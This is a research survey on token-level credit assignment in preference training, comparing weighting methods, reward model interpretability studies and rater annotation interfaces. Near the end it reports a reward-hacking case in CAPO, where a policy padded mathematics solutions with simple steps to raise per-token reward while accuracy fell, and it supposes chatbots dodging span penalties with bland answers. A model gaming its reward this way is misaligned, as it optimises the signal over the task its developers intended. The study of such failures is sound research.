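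The run with the 33.6% figure also used LoRA, which saves memory by freezing the model and training a small set of added weights. Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues in *ARCA* that LoRA keeps the policy so close to the reference model that the log-ratios of individual tokens become tiny. After rescaling, the credit can look nearly uniform or appear to concentrate on a few tokens that have no special role. The argument is about reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, but if it also applies to preference pairs, LoRA could be causing some of the instability.

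Recalculating the credits changed the resulting models. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Se-DPO won 50.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 40.8% for DPO and 41.2% for a version that froze the credits early. Its responses were longer, but it still led DPO by 9.2 points after adjustment for length. On MT-Bench, however, it scored 6.9, below DPO's 8.2. As in the tests of ADPO, the preferences came from ArmoRM, not people.

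### Faithful to the reward model, or in agreement with the rater

Credit for a token can be correct in two senses. It is faithful to the reward model if changing the token changes the model's score as the credit predicts, and it matches the rater's judgment if the same change would affect the rater's choice. Suppose a rater rejects "It is Sydney" because of the word "Sydney", but the reward model scores it badly because it has learned to give longer answers higher scores. Blaming "Sydney" would match the rater's judgment but misdescribe the reward model, so a method faithful to the model would put little blame on that word.

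Someone looking for flaws in a reward model needs credit that faithfully reflects how the model scores a response, even when that credit looks wrong. For training a policy to do what raters want, the credit needs to agree with the raters, because faithfully dividing a mistaken score trains the policy on the same mistake, now tied to specific tokens.

Faithfulness is much easier to test, because the reward model can quickly rescore an edited text. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested natural-language explanations this way in *RewardExplainer*. GPT-4o looked at two responses and named behaviours that might explain the reward model's preference. The researchers then had each behaviour added to the lower-scoring response and removed from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if the lower score rose and the higher score fell.

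Across three reward models, 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed. If the two edits were independent and each was equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25% would pass by chance. Explainers that He and colleagues trained on the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%. So an explanation that sounds sensible to a capable model often fails to describe what the reward model responds to, although some failures may come from clumsy edits. These explanations described the reward models' behaviour, whereas a method such as Process-to-Token works with the reward model's internals. TLCR's labels, however, depend on a guess much like GPT-4o's.

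*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found a good deal of disagreement between reward models and people. The researchers had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. One of the Gemma models scored words such as "love" and "wonder" highest, and slurs and words for violent crime lowest.

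Some of the patterns have little to do with value. More common words tended to score higher, even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. With that control, the effect was significant in only five of the ten models for this question, and in eight when the question asked for the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that the reward models inherit this bias from the language models they are built on. A method that faithfully reflected a reward model's scores would therefore credit ordinary words that no rater had noticed.

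The human ranking came from a website where 12,515 visitors had chosen between pairs of things with Wikipedia pages, about 1.8 million times in all. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between a reward model and this ranking was 0.29, which means that they put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order. Two reward models agreed on about 78%. People ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average, out of more than 7,000. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one "Sports bra" and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. People ranked "Black people" around 200th and the models around 6,600th, perhaps because training against harmful text had led the models to avoid naming groups at all.

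The visitors were not the raters whose choices trained these models, and they saw pictures alongside the names. One-word answers are also rare in reward model training, and a word's score as a whole answer may differ from its effect inside a paragraph. These limitations less easily explain why the reward models disagree with each other, since they all scored the same items. If two reward models can score "Sydney" or "definitely" differently, dividing their scores among tokens will give different credit even when the method of division is perfect.

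### Testing credit against known errors

Researchers could test the pattern in the salary example by planting errors in several hundred correct responses of about 100 tokens. They would change one fact in each response and count how often the changed token is among the five with the lowest credit, which would happen 5% of the time by chance. A second set of changes, equally unexpected but harmless, would show how much of the success comes from giving low credit to unusual words. Because the positions of planted errors are known, the test doesn't depend on human annotators to find them. Annotators can miss even inserted nonsense, as they did in the translation study by Kocmi and colleagues.

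Testing a method on faults that nobody planted would still require human marks. The errors that workers highlighted for Wu, Hu and colleagues could be used, and translation researchers already compare automatic error detectors with annotators' marks. A method should be compared with a second person rather than held to perfect agreement. In the translation data, two professionals' marks overlapped with an F1 of 0.51 at best, so a method that reached 0.45 on the same texts would do almost as well as a second professional.

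Jiang and colleagues found that the first token of a wrong passage usually had a low probability and the following tokens had much higher ones, since each continues what came before. If a model wrongly writes "Sydney" as two tokens, the first commits it to the error, so that token's advantage should carry nearly all the blame. A person would highlight the whole word, so the comparison should add up the credit within each marked span to avoid counting the second token as a miss.

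Some preferences can't be traced to a few tokens. If a rater chose a response for its patient tone, almost uniform credit may be the best description of that choice, and a method that gives most of the credit to five tokens would be wrong. A test made up only of factual errors would favour such a method, so the test set should also include pairs that differ in tone or organisation throughout, to check whether the method spreads credit across the response in those cases.

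## Whether training on selected tokens works better

Planted errors would test credit directly. More often, researchers turn the credit into weights, train a model with them, and see whether it scores higher than a model trained with equal weights. The weighted DPO loss is still $-\log\sigma(m)$, but each token's log-ratio $a_t$ now has a weight $\omega_t$ in the margin:

$$m = \beta\Big[\sum_t \omega_t^{w}\,a_t^{w} - \sum_t \omega_t^{l}\,a_t^{l}\Big]$$

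If training treats the weights as constants, each weight multiplies its token's coefficient in the update. Weights of 1 give ordinary DPO. Masking frequent tokens uses only weights of 0 and 1, and Se-DPO uses weights that change during training.

Weights can change the result for reasons unrelated to credit. Suppose a method halves every weight in rejected responses. The opening "The capital of Australia is" then no longer cancels, because its tokens get about +0.04 from one response and −0.02 from the other, so the update makes the opening more probable. Write $g^w$ and $g^l$ for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. With the same weight $\omega$ on every rejected token, the update follows

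$$g^w - \omega g^l = \omega\,(g^w - g^l) + (1-\omega)\,g^w$$

The first part is a smaller DPO step, and the second trains the model to imitate the chosen response. A method that penalises some rejected tokens less therefore adds some imitation, regardless of which tokens they are.

### How each method sets its weights

The selection rule that needs the least computation uses only the policy's own probabilities. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) starts from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model. SimPO replaces each log-ratio with the policy's log-probability, averages over the response instead of summing, and sets a target margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one. ConfPO takes that average only over tokens whose probability is at or below the mean token probability in the same response.

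Suppose the policy has learned Australia's capital and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, in a response where the mean token probability is 0.74. ConfPO drops "Canberra", the word that decided the preference, and keeps the comma after it, which has a probability of 0.1 because a full stop was more likely. In the rejected response, ConfPO keeps "Sydney" because its probability is low.

In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a second model to choose which tokens to train on. Their method, SePO, trains a small model with DPO and scores every token in the dataset by that model's log-ratio. The larger policy then trains on the highest-scoring 30% of tokens in each chosen response and the lowest-scoring 30% in each rejected one. A model with 1.1 billion parameters can be used to select tokens for a policy with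 13 billion.

SePO's selection partly resembles ConfPO's, because in chosen responses both favour tokens to which a model gave low probability. SePO scores a token by its log-ratio, which can't exceed $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ because no probability can exceed 1. A chosen token that the small reference model gave a probability of 0.95 can therefore score at most 0.05, while one given 0.1 can reach 2.3. Rejected tokens have no such limit, because a probability can fall a long way from any starting point.

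Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, keep every token but weight it by an estimate of its reward. They argue that DPO would work best on data in which every token had the same expected reward, and they use importance weights to make real data resemble such data. The estimate comes from two models: $\pi^+$, trained with DPO on the labels as given, and $\pi^-$, trained with the labels reversed. The weight is

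$$\omega_t = \exp\!\Big(\mu \cdot \text{clamp}\big(\log \tfrac{\pi^+(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^-(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\, -0.5,\, 1.5\big)\Big)$$

with $\mu = 1$ for chosen responses and $-1$ for rejected ones. The clamp cuts off values outside the range, so chosen tokens get weights from 0.61 to 4.48 and rejected tokens get weights from 0.22 to 1.65.

*GAW-PO* leaves chosen tokens at 1 and asks what else would happen if training made a rejected token less likely. For each rejected token, the method computes the gradient that would raise its probability. It takes the dot product of that gradient with the gradient of the chosen response in the same pair, and with the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset. The larger of the two results is $s_t$, and the weight is

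$$\omega_t = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

If $s_t$ is large and positive, pushing the token down would also undo some of what the model is learning from chosen responses, so the token gets a smaller penalty. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The largest weight in a response can therefore be at most 2.7 times the smallest.

These weights depend on context. One prompt in the paper required a JSON array and nothing else, and the rejected response put the array inside a code block. The marker that opened the block got a high weight, while correctly copied drug names got low ones. The same marker got a low weight in a response to a prompt without that instruction.

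Two other methods use different signals. *TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets the weight to $1 + \alpha\hat r_t$ in chosen responses and $1 - \alpha\hat r_t$ in rejected ones, where $\hat r_t$ is the implicit token reward from an earlier DPO run and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes TBPO, which compares the two tokens at each position and treats the chosen response's token as the preferred one. In the Australian pair, this correctly compares "Canberra" with "Sydney", but two positions later it compares "not" with "of", which no rater did. One extra word early in a response would also shift every later comparison. TBPO includes a correction for differences in the text before the two tokens, but the preference at each position is still an assumption.

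### The reported gains

Each of these comparisons comes from the paper that introduced the method.

| Method | Model and preference data | Tokens used | Test | Baseline | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfPO | Mistral-7B-Base, UltraFeedback | 40–45% | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted win rate | SimPO, 27.1% | 28.9% |
| SePO | LLaMA2-Chat-13B, UltraFeedback | 30% | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted win rate | SimPO, 16.4% | 17.5% |
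| TIS-DPO | LLaMA2-7B, PKU-SafeRLHF | All, weighted | Share of responses a safety classifier accepts | DPO, 74.4% | 96.7% |
| GAW-PO | Olmo-3-7B, about 209,000 pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO | All, rejected ones weighted | Mean of 11 benchmarks | DPO, 41.0 | 42.0 |
| TGDPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairs ranked by PairRM | All, weighted | Arena-Hard win rate | DPO, 30.4% | 34.3% |

Several gains are small. Across four models, ConfPO's length-adjusted lead over SimPO ranged from 0.3 to 2.1 points, and Yoon and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 1.6 points for the win rates. On Arena-Hard, SePO's lead over SimPO with the 13-billion-parameter model was 0.8 points, or four prompts out of 500.

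TIS-DPO's gain is much too large to be noise. Scores for helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed about the same, which suggests that the model didn't do well on the safety test, which used harmful requests, just by refusing everything. TIS-DPO trains three models, but the extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because ordinary DPO trained for three times as long reached only 79.8%. The results table should be read with some caution because it repeats values that ought to be independent. With LLaMA2-7B, for example, one version of TIS-DPO has exactly the same eight safety, helpfulness and MT-Bench scores as a different method.

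### Likely tokens against unlikely ones

Yoon and colleagues tested their rule by reversing it. They trained with SimPO on all tokens, on only the low-probability tokens, and on only the high-probability ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, training on the low-probability tokens produced a better model than training on all tokens. Training on the high-probability tokens produced almost no improvement over the starting model and sometimes made it worse.

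They conclude that predictable tokens carry little information about preferences. But a token's gradient shrinks as its probability approaches 1, so training only on predictable tokens leaves out most of the gradient. We would therefore expect a similar result even if raters had weighed every word equally.

Another result from the same experiment counts against their conclusion. All three models learned to rank the training pairs accurately, each using only its own subset of tokens. Each pair appeared once in training, so memorisation can't easily explain this. The predictable tokens evidently helped to distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, but learning to do so didn't improve what the model wrote.

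### Would random weights do as well?

A random control shows whether a method needs its particular weights or would work with any uneven set. Three of the papers include one.

| Method and test | Equal weights | Random weights or mask | The method's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfPO, Mistral-7B-Base, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 27.1 | 23.3 | 28.9 |
| ConfPO, Llama-3-8B-Base, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 27.0 | 24.0 | 28.3 |
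| TIS-DPO, LLaMA2-7B, safe responses | 74.9 | 21 | 96.7 |
| GAW-PO, Olmo-3-7B, mean of 11 benchmarks | 45.7 | 44.5 | 47.8 |

Random weights came last every time, so it matters which tokens get the weight, and a sparse or uneven update isn't enough by itself. However, each control also differs from its method in other ways.

ConfPO's random mask kept the same share of tokens as the real mask, so it dropped more than half of the unlikely tokens, which produce most of the gradient, and kept many that produce hardly any. That alone would make its results worse. The researchers also tried 18 combinations of two settings for ConfPO on each model, and don't report a separate search for the random mask.

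Liu and colleagues report that the random weights in the TIS-DPO control lay between the clamp limits of −0.5 and 1.5. If that is literally true and the weights were spread evenly, a quarter of them were negative and trained the model in the wrong direction on those tokens. This could explain the safety rate of 21%, which is far below that of ordinary DPO. The equal weights were all 1, whereas the real weights can be nearly three times as high for chosen tokens as for rejected ones. Part of the gain may come from this shift towards imitating chosen responses. Giving every chosen token the average chosen weight, and every rejected token the average rejected weight, would measure that part.

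*GAW-PO* has the most informative controls. Its equal-weight version gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the mean of the method's weights. All the runs in that row used $\beta = 0.002$, a setting at which the model trained with ordinary DPO lost almost all of its ability on the benchmarks. Penalising all rejected tokens about half as much prevented most of that loss. Choosing which tokens to penalise less added another 2.1 points.

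More than half of those 2.1 points come from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where the scores were 75.4 and 62.4. Without it, the lead is about 1 point. A variant of GAW-PO that replaced the single average of chosen gradients with two group averages scored 63.0 on HumanEval+, about as low as equal weights, so this score can drop sharply even when the weights follow nearly the same principle. The random weights also ranged from 0 to 1, while the method's ranged from 0.27 to 0.73. Shuffling the method's weights within each response would keep their spread and change only their positions.

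### Leaving tokens out, or changing the loss

The SePO paper doesn't include a control with randomly selected tokens, but Yang and colleagues did vary the share of tokens they kept. With LLaMA2-Chat-7B, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.4% when they kept a tenth of the tokens to 14.8% when they kept half. It stayed at about 14.7% when they kept more, up to nine tenths.

Training on half the tokens was enough, but leaving out the other half didn't make the model better. SimPO, which uses every token, scored 13.6% with the same model. SePO beat it by about the same margin whether it trained on half the tokens or nearly all of them. Most of that margin must come from some other difference between the two methods, such as the form of the loss or its settings.

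Poor token selection left LLaMA2-Chat-7B worse than before preference training when the researchers trained the small selecting model on less than half of the data. The 13-billion-parameter model needed a selector trained on at least 70% of the data. SePO also did less well on mathematics and coding, where it had the best score in only 40% of the comparisons. The researchers suggest that training on scattered tokens interrupts the chain of reasoning that such answers need.

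SePO's best result came from training on HH-RLHF, a human preference dataset of older and weaker responses. Training LLaMA2-Chat-13B on it with DPO lowered the model's Arena-Hard win rate from 12.0% to 10.6%, and SimPO lowered it to 11.4%, while SePO raised it to 13.6%. Selection may have protected a strong model from imitating poor text, but that benefit would arise whether or not raters had cared about the selected words.

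TGDPO gives another reason to doubt that precise credit produces the gains. Zhu and colleagues took token rewards from two DPO models, which won 34.8% and 41.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The policies trained with those rewards won 42.8% and 43.9%, and both scored 34.3% on Arena-Hard. The two sets of rewards may have agreed on the tokens that matter, or the exact rewards may have little effect on the trained policy.

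### Length, tuning and judges

Training on selected tokens can change the length of a model's responses, and judges often favour longer ones. With Llama-3-8B-Base, ConfPO had a plain win rate of 32.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 25.7% for SimPO, but its responses were also 52% longer on average. After the benchmark's adjustment for length, the gain fell from 7 points to 1.3. The extra length may come from how ConfPO treats the token that ends a response. If the policy is confident about where to stop, ConfPO leaves that token out, so the model gets less training on when to finish. However, Yang and colleagues suggest that dropping some end tokens helps SePO avoid overlong responses, so leaving them out could make responses longer or shorter. ConfPO's responses were about as long as SimPO's on the other three models, so length can't explain all of its gains.

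Tuning can produce a difference almost as large as the gain over SimPO. Yoon and colleagues tried three cutoffs for counting a token as unlikely. With Mistral-7B-Base, the length-adjusted win rate was 28.9% with the ordinary mean probability as the cutoff, 28.2% with a fixed cutoff of 0.6, and 27.2% with the geometric mean, a gap of 1.7 points between the best and worst. They also applied their rule to DPO and gained 4.0 to 5.2 points, but they compared against public DPO models that other researchers had trained.

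A difference in learning rate probably accounts for much of GAW-PO's 1-point lead in the main comparison, where GAW-PO trained at a rate of 0.00001 and ordinary DPO at a fifth of that. When the researchers gave both methods the higher rate and varied $\beta$, the two performed about equally well at the $\beta$ used in the main comparison, and ordinary DPO was sometimes better at $\beta = 0.02$. GAW-PO's main advantage seems to be that it still works under much stronger training. It pulled ahead only when $\beta$ was 0.01 or lower, where ordinary DPO broke down, and at $\beta = 0.002$ it also beat ordinary DPO's best result at any setting.

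None of the scores in the five papers with results here came from people. GPT-4 models judged ConfPO, SePO and TGDPO, while TIS-DPO's evaluation combined GPT-4 with automatic scoring models. GAW-PO avoids judge bias by using questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, reasoning and coding, but such questions don't measure what people prefer. Models also made many of the training labels, including UltraFeedback's and the rankings for TGDPO and some ConfPO runs.

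### When other researchers ran the methods

*GAW-PO* also tests three token-weighting methods from other groups on the same model and data. TIS-DPO averaged 41.3 on the 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.0 for DPO. If results on different benchmarks vary independently, the difference is about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

The other two methods, TI-DPO and AAO, did slightly worse than DPO. TI-DPO, which gives more weight to tokens whose input embeddings have a large gradient, averaged 40.9. AAO, which uses embeddings that ignore context to find tokens with a close match in the other response and gives those tokens less weight, averaged 40.5.

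These are not exact replications, because the researchers ran TI-DPO without one part of its loss and used fixed thresholds where AAO normally learns them. They were also promoting their own method, and their tests were very different from the safety prompts on which TIS-DPO did so well. Still, all three methods had outperformed equal weighting in their original papers, and none clearly did so here.

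### What a higher score says about raters

A gain from weighting tokens can be evidence about raters only if the weights depend on their judgments. ConfPO computes its mask from the policy's probabilities alone, so swapping a pair's labels before the first step wouldn't change which tokens it keeps. The mask therefore contains no information about which words influenced the rater's choice, and a higher score can only show that unlikely tokens are efficient to train on. The same is true of masking frequent tokens, since swapping labels doesn't change how often a word occurs.

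GAW-PO uses the label for which response won, but within the pair it measures only how the updates for different tokens interfere with one another. A rejected answer might contain a rude phrase that no rater minded. GAW-PO would still penalize the phrase heavily if lowering its probability didn't interfere with the chosen response.

SePO and TIS-DPO have a better claim to finding the words that decide a preference, because their weights come from models trained on many labels. If raters often reject answers that help with a crime, those models can learn which phrases such answers share. Liu and colleagues checked this by asking GPT-4 which words made a response harmless. On average, TIS-DPO's weights ranked those words above 88% of the tokens in the response, compared with about 50% for random weights. A version that got its weights by prompting one model to act as a harmless and then a harmful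 assistant reached 69%, but did no better than ordinary DPO with Mistral-7B. Weights can therefore match GPT-4's words better than chance without improving training.

The words also came from GPT-4, not from the raters. The researchers gave GPT-4 an example answer that listed "unethical", which is plausible, but also "use" and "any".

The TIS-DPO weights rise towards the end of long responses, both chosen and rejected. This is another pattern that is hard to attribute to raters, because de Langis and colleagues' raters skipped the most words there. Liu and colleagues regard the rise as a bias that probably occurs because the models have more context later in a response. When they reduced each successive token's weight by 0.5%, the share of safe responses rose from 96.7% to 97.9%.

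A better benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the selected tokens mattered to raters, and for ConfPO and frequent-token masking it is no evidence. For SePO and TIS-DPO, it would be stronger evidence if the gain disappeared when researchers shuffled the weights among equally predictable tokens in the same response. Even then, the selected tokens might be the ones a model learns most from rather than the ones raters reacted to. To find out, researchers would need raters to mark the words that influenced them or to choose again between edited responses.

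## Choosing what to ask raters and how to use the answers

Anyone who collects new preference data has to decide how much text each judgement covers, what to ask about it and how training will use the answer. These decisions limit each other, because no training method can recover a location that raters never recorded, and recording an exact location is no use if training spreads the judgement over the whole response.

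Suppose a response says that the Australian parliament moved to Canberra in 1917. The only error is the year, which should be 1927. A rater can point to it, someone else can check it, and correcting it repairs the response. Now suppose that every fact is right but the response takes five paragraphs to reach the answer. No single word is wrong, and raters asked to highlight the fault might reasonably mark different passages, so a judgement of the whole response describes this fault better.

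For some common qualities, the table lists a unit of text to rate, a question to ask raters and a way to use their answers in training. These choices are an interpretation of the evidence so far, because no experiment has compared all the options.

| Quality | Unit | Question for the rater | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| False date or name | Phrase or claim | Is this true, and what should it say? | Minimal pair with the fact corrected, or a penalty on the phrase |
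| Faulty reasoning | Sentence or step | Does this step follow? | Reward for each step, alongside a larger one for the result |
| Rude or irrelevant remark | Span chosen by the rater | What do you dislike here, and why? | Pair made by rewriting the span |
| Missing caveat | Whole response | What is missing? | Pair made by adding the caveat |
| Tone, structure, length | Whole response | Which response is better? | Target for a reward model |

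The table omits tokens because a tokenizer may split "Canberra" into pieces that mean nothing to a reader. Raters can mark words instead, and software can convert the marked words into tokens. Mouse and gaze records can be collected without asking raters anything, but they only show where people looked, not what they objected to.

Some faults involve two parts of a response. If a response makes the same point twice or contradicts itself, deleting either sentence may fix it. Highlighting only the second sentence does not show that it is bad on its own, so an interface for such faults should let raters link two spans.

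Asking annotators why they marked a span helps to show whether the mark applies to those words or to the whole response. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) built their list of reasons from a pilot in which three annotators explained their marks on 100 responses in their own words. The researchers grouped these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a span and 19 for disliking one. Four new annotators then ticked an average of 3.8 reasons per mark. Some reasons, such as a factual error, apply to the highlighted words. Others, such as ignoring the user's instructions, apply to the whole response, so it would be a mistake to turn them into a penalty on whichever sentence the annotator highlighted.

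A correction is even more informative because it shows what would have been acceptable. It also takes more effort, so CH-Wang and colleagues had a language model do the rewriting. They acknowledge that versions partway through a chain of edits may be worse than the original because these versions mix styles or aims.

### Comparing claims instead of paragraphs

Researchers can also split responses into smaller pieces for raters to read while still asking them to label whole responses. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface in which GPT-4 splits both responses into claims that each contain one piece of information, keeping the original wording where possible. Another model scores each claim's relevance to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in a paler grey. Lines connect similar claims in the two responses, so raters may notice from a claim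 without a line that the other response leaves something out. They can read the full text at any time.

The researchers recruited 160 people online, each of whom made five comparisons with DxHF and five with ordinary side-by-side text. Their choices matched the label in HH-RLHF 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, a statistically significant difference. Among the 138 people who were not always fully certain, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. DxHF added an average of 18 seconds to each comparison.

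The extra 18 seconds seem worthwhile. By the formula used earlier for the information in a label, a choice that is right 61.6% of the time carries about 0.04 bits, and one that is right 66.3% of the time carries about 0.08. Because the information doubles, the extra time is worthwhile whenever an ordinary comparison takes longer than 18 seconds. Reading two responses of at least five sentences each, as in this study, usually takes longer than that.

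However, the study used only ten pairs of responses, chosen to avoid specialist topics and large differences in length. The significance test shows that other people would probably benefit on those ten pairs, but it is much weaker evidence that people would benefit on other pairs.

It is also unclear which feature helped. In a follow-up with 36 people, each version of the interface received 108 judgements. People chose correctly 72 times (66.7%) with the full interface, 71 times (65.7%) without the connecting lines and 68 times (63.0%) without the shading.

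The shading could bias raters as well as help them, because a model determines which claims look important. Shi and colleagues found that DxHF made people's answers less varied and closer to the consensus, which would also happen if everyone followed the same cues. Shading claims at random for some raters would show how much the shading influences choices. The researchers say the interface doesn't suit judgements of coherence, tone or style, and one participant warned that it was easy to stop reading the text as a whole. Each pair still provides one label for training, because raters using DxHF don't report which claims decided their choice.

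### The wording of the question

Raters can answer a different question from the one researchers had in mind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried changing only the question in their grid game. Three groups of nine people compared paths taken by a vehicle. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the third "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

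Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly but significantly towards the partial-return model, in which people add up the rewards along the path. Asking about decision-making moved them slightly towards the regret model, but not significantly.

In another version of the game, the vehicle could enter tunnels that sent it to a random place. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider both the rewards so far and the prospects from the final position. Instead, the question significantly increased how well people's answers agreed with the regret model, which scores the decisions themselves.

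Getting raters to follow the assumed preference model doesn't guarantee better training. Ten people who learned to judge by partial return did so much more consistently than an untrained group, but the reward functions learned from their choices produced good behaviour less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this happened because the partial-return model fails to identify the right reward function in some tasks.

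Partial return and regret predict the same choices between complete responses to one prompt, so the distinction matters mainly for excerpts and conversations. The wording of the question still matters for complete responses, because raters asked "Which response is better?" must each decide whether a polite wrong answer beats a blunt correct one. The experiments used small groups and a game, so they give a reason to test a question's wording but don't show which wording works for text.

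### Ratings, comparisons and highlighting tools

Developers often ask people to compare two responses rather than rate each one because they expect comparisons to be more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 annotators from a graduate course and 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. The same people rated each response from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two responses or said they had no preference. Two people judged each pair.

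Agreement was almost equal in the two formats, with a kappa of 0.38 between the two annotators when the researchers inferred a preference from their ratings and 0.40 when people chose directly.

An annotator's choice matched the preference implied by the same person's ratings only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, but in 12% of cases the choice and the ratings favored opposite responses.

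The pairs that raters disagreed on most sharply also depended on the format. The sets from ratings and comparisons overlapped by only about 25%, not far above chance. A team that deletes "ambiguous" pairs after collecting comparisons would therefore delete mostly different pairs than a team that collected ratings. Pooling all four labels for each pair barely raised agreement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 for the pool and 0.44 for comparisons alone.

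Adding a highlighting tool can coincide with lower agreement between annotators. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (2023), Gooding, Werner and Cărbune had six trained annotators judge sets of five summaries. Average kappa was 0.59 with the interface the annotators had used for six months and 0.46 with a new one that allowed highlighting.

The new interface may not have caused the lower agreement, because the task changed at the same time. Annotators had picked one best summary in the old interface, but ranked as many as they liked in the new one. They were also unfamiliar with the new interface, and kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations.

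The study shows that a highlighted word is not necessarily one that an annotator liked or disliked. Clicking a word highlighted every occurrence of it in the article and the summaries, so annotators could use the tool to look things up. They selected words they wanted to check, and nearly two thirds of these were nouns.

One annotator selected 509 of the 1,836 highlighted words and another selected none, although all six called the feature useful. On documents that the two most active annotators both highlighted, the words they both selected made up 22% of one person's selections and 56% of the other's, a Jaccard index of about 0.19. The index was similar in the mouse-tracking study, at 0.16, for the words raters dwelt on when they made the same choice.

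### What 1,000 hours of rating can buy

Marking seems to add little time once a rater has read the text. CH-Wang and colleagues recorded an average of 419 seconds for a plain comparison and 455 seconds for a comparison with marks and reasons. Raters marked an average of 9.4 disliked spans per pair.

| | Plain comparison | Comparison with marks |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per pair | 419 | 455 |
| Pairs in 1,000 hours | about 8,600 | about 7,900 |
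| Disliked spans | none | about 74,000 |

On these figures, a team gives up about 700 comparisons and gains 74,000 marks. The timing may be too favourable, because it allows only 36 extra seconds to highlight about ten spans, liked and disliked, and tick almost 40 reasons. Marking may have replaced some of the thinking annotators would otherwise have done before choosing. Even if each mark added 30 seconds to the plain comparison, 1,000 hours would still produce about 4,900 pairs and 46,000 disliked spans.

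The number of marks greatly overstates the amount of evidence, because marks from the same pair and the same person tend to resemble one another. A rater who dislikes long introductions may mark three sentences of one introduction, then do the same in the next response. Survey researchers have a standard formula for this. If $n$ marks come in groups of $m$, and marks within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

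$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent marks for estimating an average, such as the share of complaints that concern wordiness. With 9.4 marks per pair and a correlation of 0.3, the 74,000 marks are worth about 21,000.

A rater's habits can matter far more, because they affect every pair the rater judges. Suppose 25 raters work 40 hours each, and any two marks by the same rater have a correlation of 0.01. Each rater makes nearly 3,000 marks, so the formula reduces the 74,000 marks to about 2,400. With the same correlation, it would reduce the 8,600 plain comparisons to about 1,900, so marking would lose most of its apparent advantage.

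Hiring 250 raters for four hours each would make their marks as informative as about 18,800 independent marks, ignoring the time needed to train more people. The correlations are invented, but spreading the work across more raters has the same effect in general. For learning what a broad public dislikes, adding raters usually helps more than collecting more marks from each one.

CH-Wang and colleagues suggest some variants that would require less work from annotators, but they have not tested them. Annotators could read one response instead of two, mark only the one or two spans they feel most strongly about, or skip the reasons. Reading only one response would save time but remove the comparison, which is the only step where annotators weigh a response's faults against its merits.

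### Keeping local rewards from replacing the goal

A language model can learn to avoid marked faults without becoming more useful. Xie, Shi and colleagues ran into this with mathematics problems in *CAPO* (2025). A large language model that knew the correct answer identified faulty steps in each attempted solution, and every token received the reward

$$r_t = C\,v - P\,e_t$$

where $v$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $e_t$ is 1 for tokens in a faulty step and 0 elsewhere. The weights $C$ and $P$ determine how much the final answer and the steps count.

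| Token belongs to | $C=2$, $P=1$ | $C=2$, $P=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| A sound step in a correct solution | 2 | 2 |
| A faulty step in a correct solution | 1 | −3 |
| A sound step in a wrong solution | 0 | 0 |
| A faulty step in a wrong solution | −1 | −5 |

With the heavier penalty, a faulty step on the way to a correct answer earns less than a sound step on the way to a wrong one. The policy responded by writing longer solutions. Its average reward per token rose while its accuracy fell, which Xie and colleagues explain by its learning to write many simple, correct steps. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores on three mathematics benchmarks average 30.2% for a penalty of 1 and 26.2% for a penalty of 5. (The averages printed in the paper are lower and don't match its individual scores.)

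Their remedy is to keep $C$ larger than $P$, so that every token in a correct solution receives more than any token in a wrong one. The evidence for an exact ratio is weak, because penalties of 0.1 and 2 gave averages of 29.3% and 29.5%, both close to the best result. Only the heaviest penalty clearly lowered the average.

Human marks could cause the same problem. If training penalises disliked spans heavily, a chatbot can avoid most penalties by giving short, bland answers. Giving more weight to the judgement of the whole response than to the marks should reduce that risk. Nobody has yet established suitable weights for human preferences.

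Rewards can also be too fine-grained. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared token and step rewards in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, where language models shopped on a simulated website and solved box-pushing puzzles. They trained a reward model on pairs of complete attempts using a form of DPO, then computed its log-ratios either for each token or for each step, which contained some reasoning and an action.

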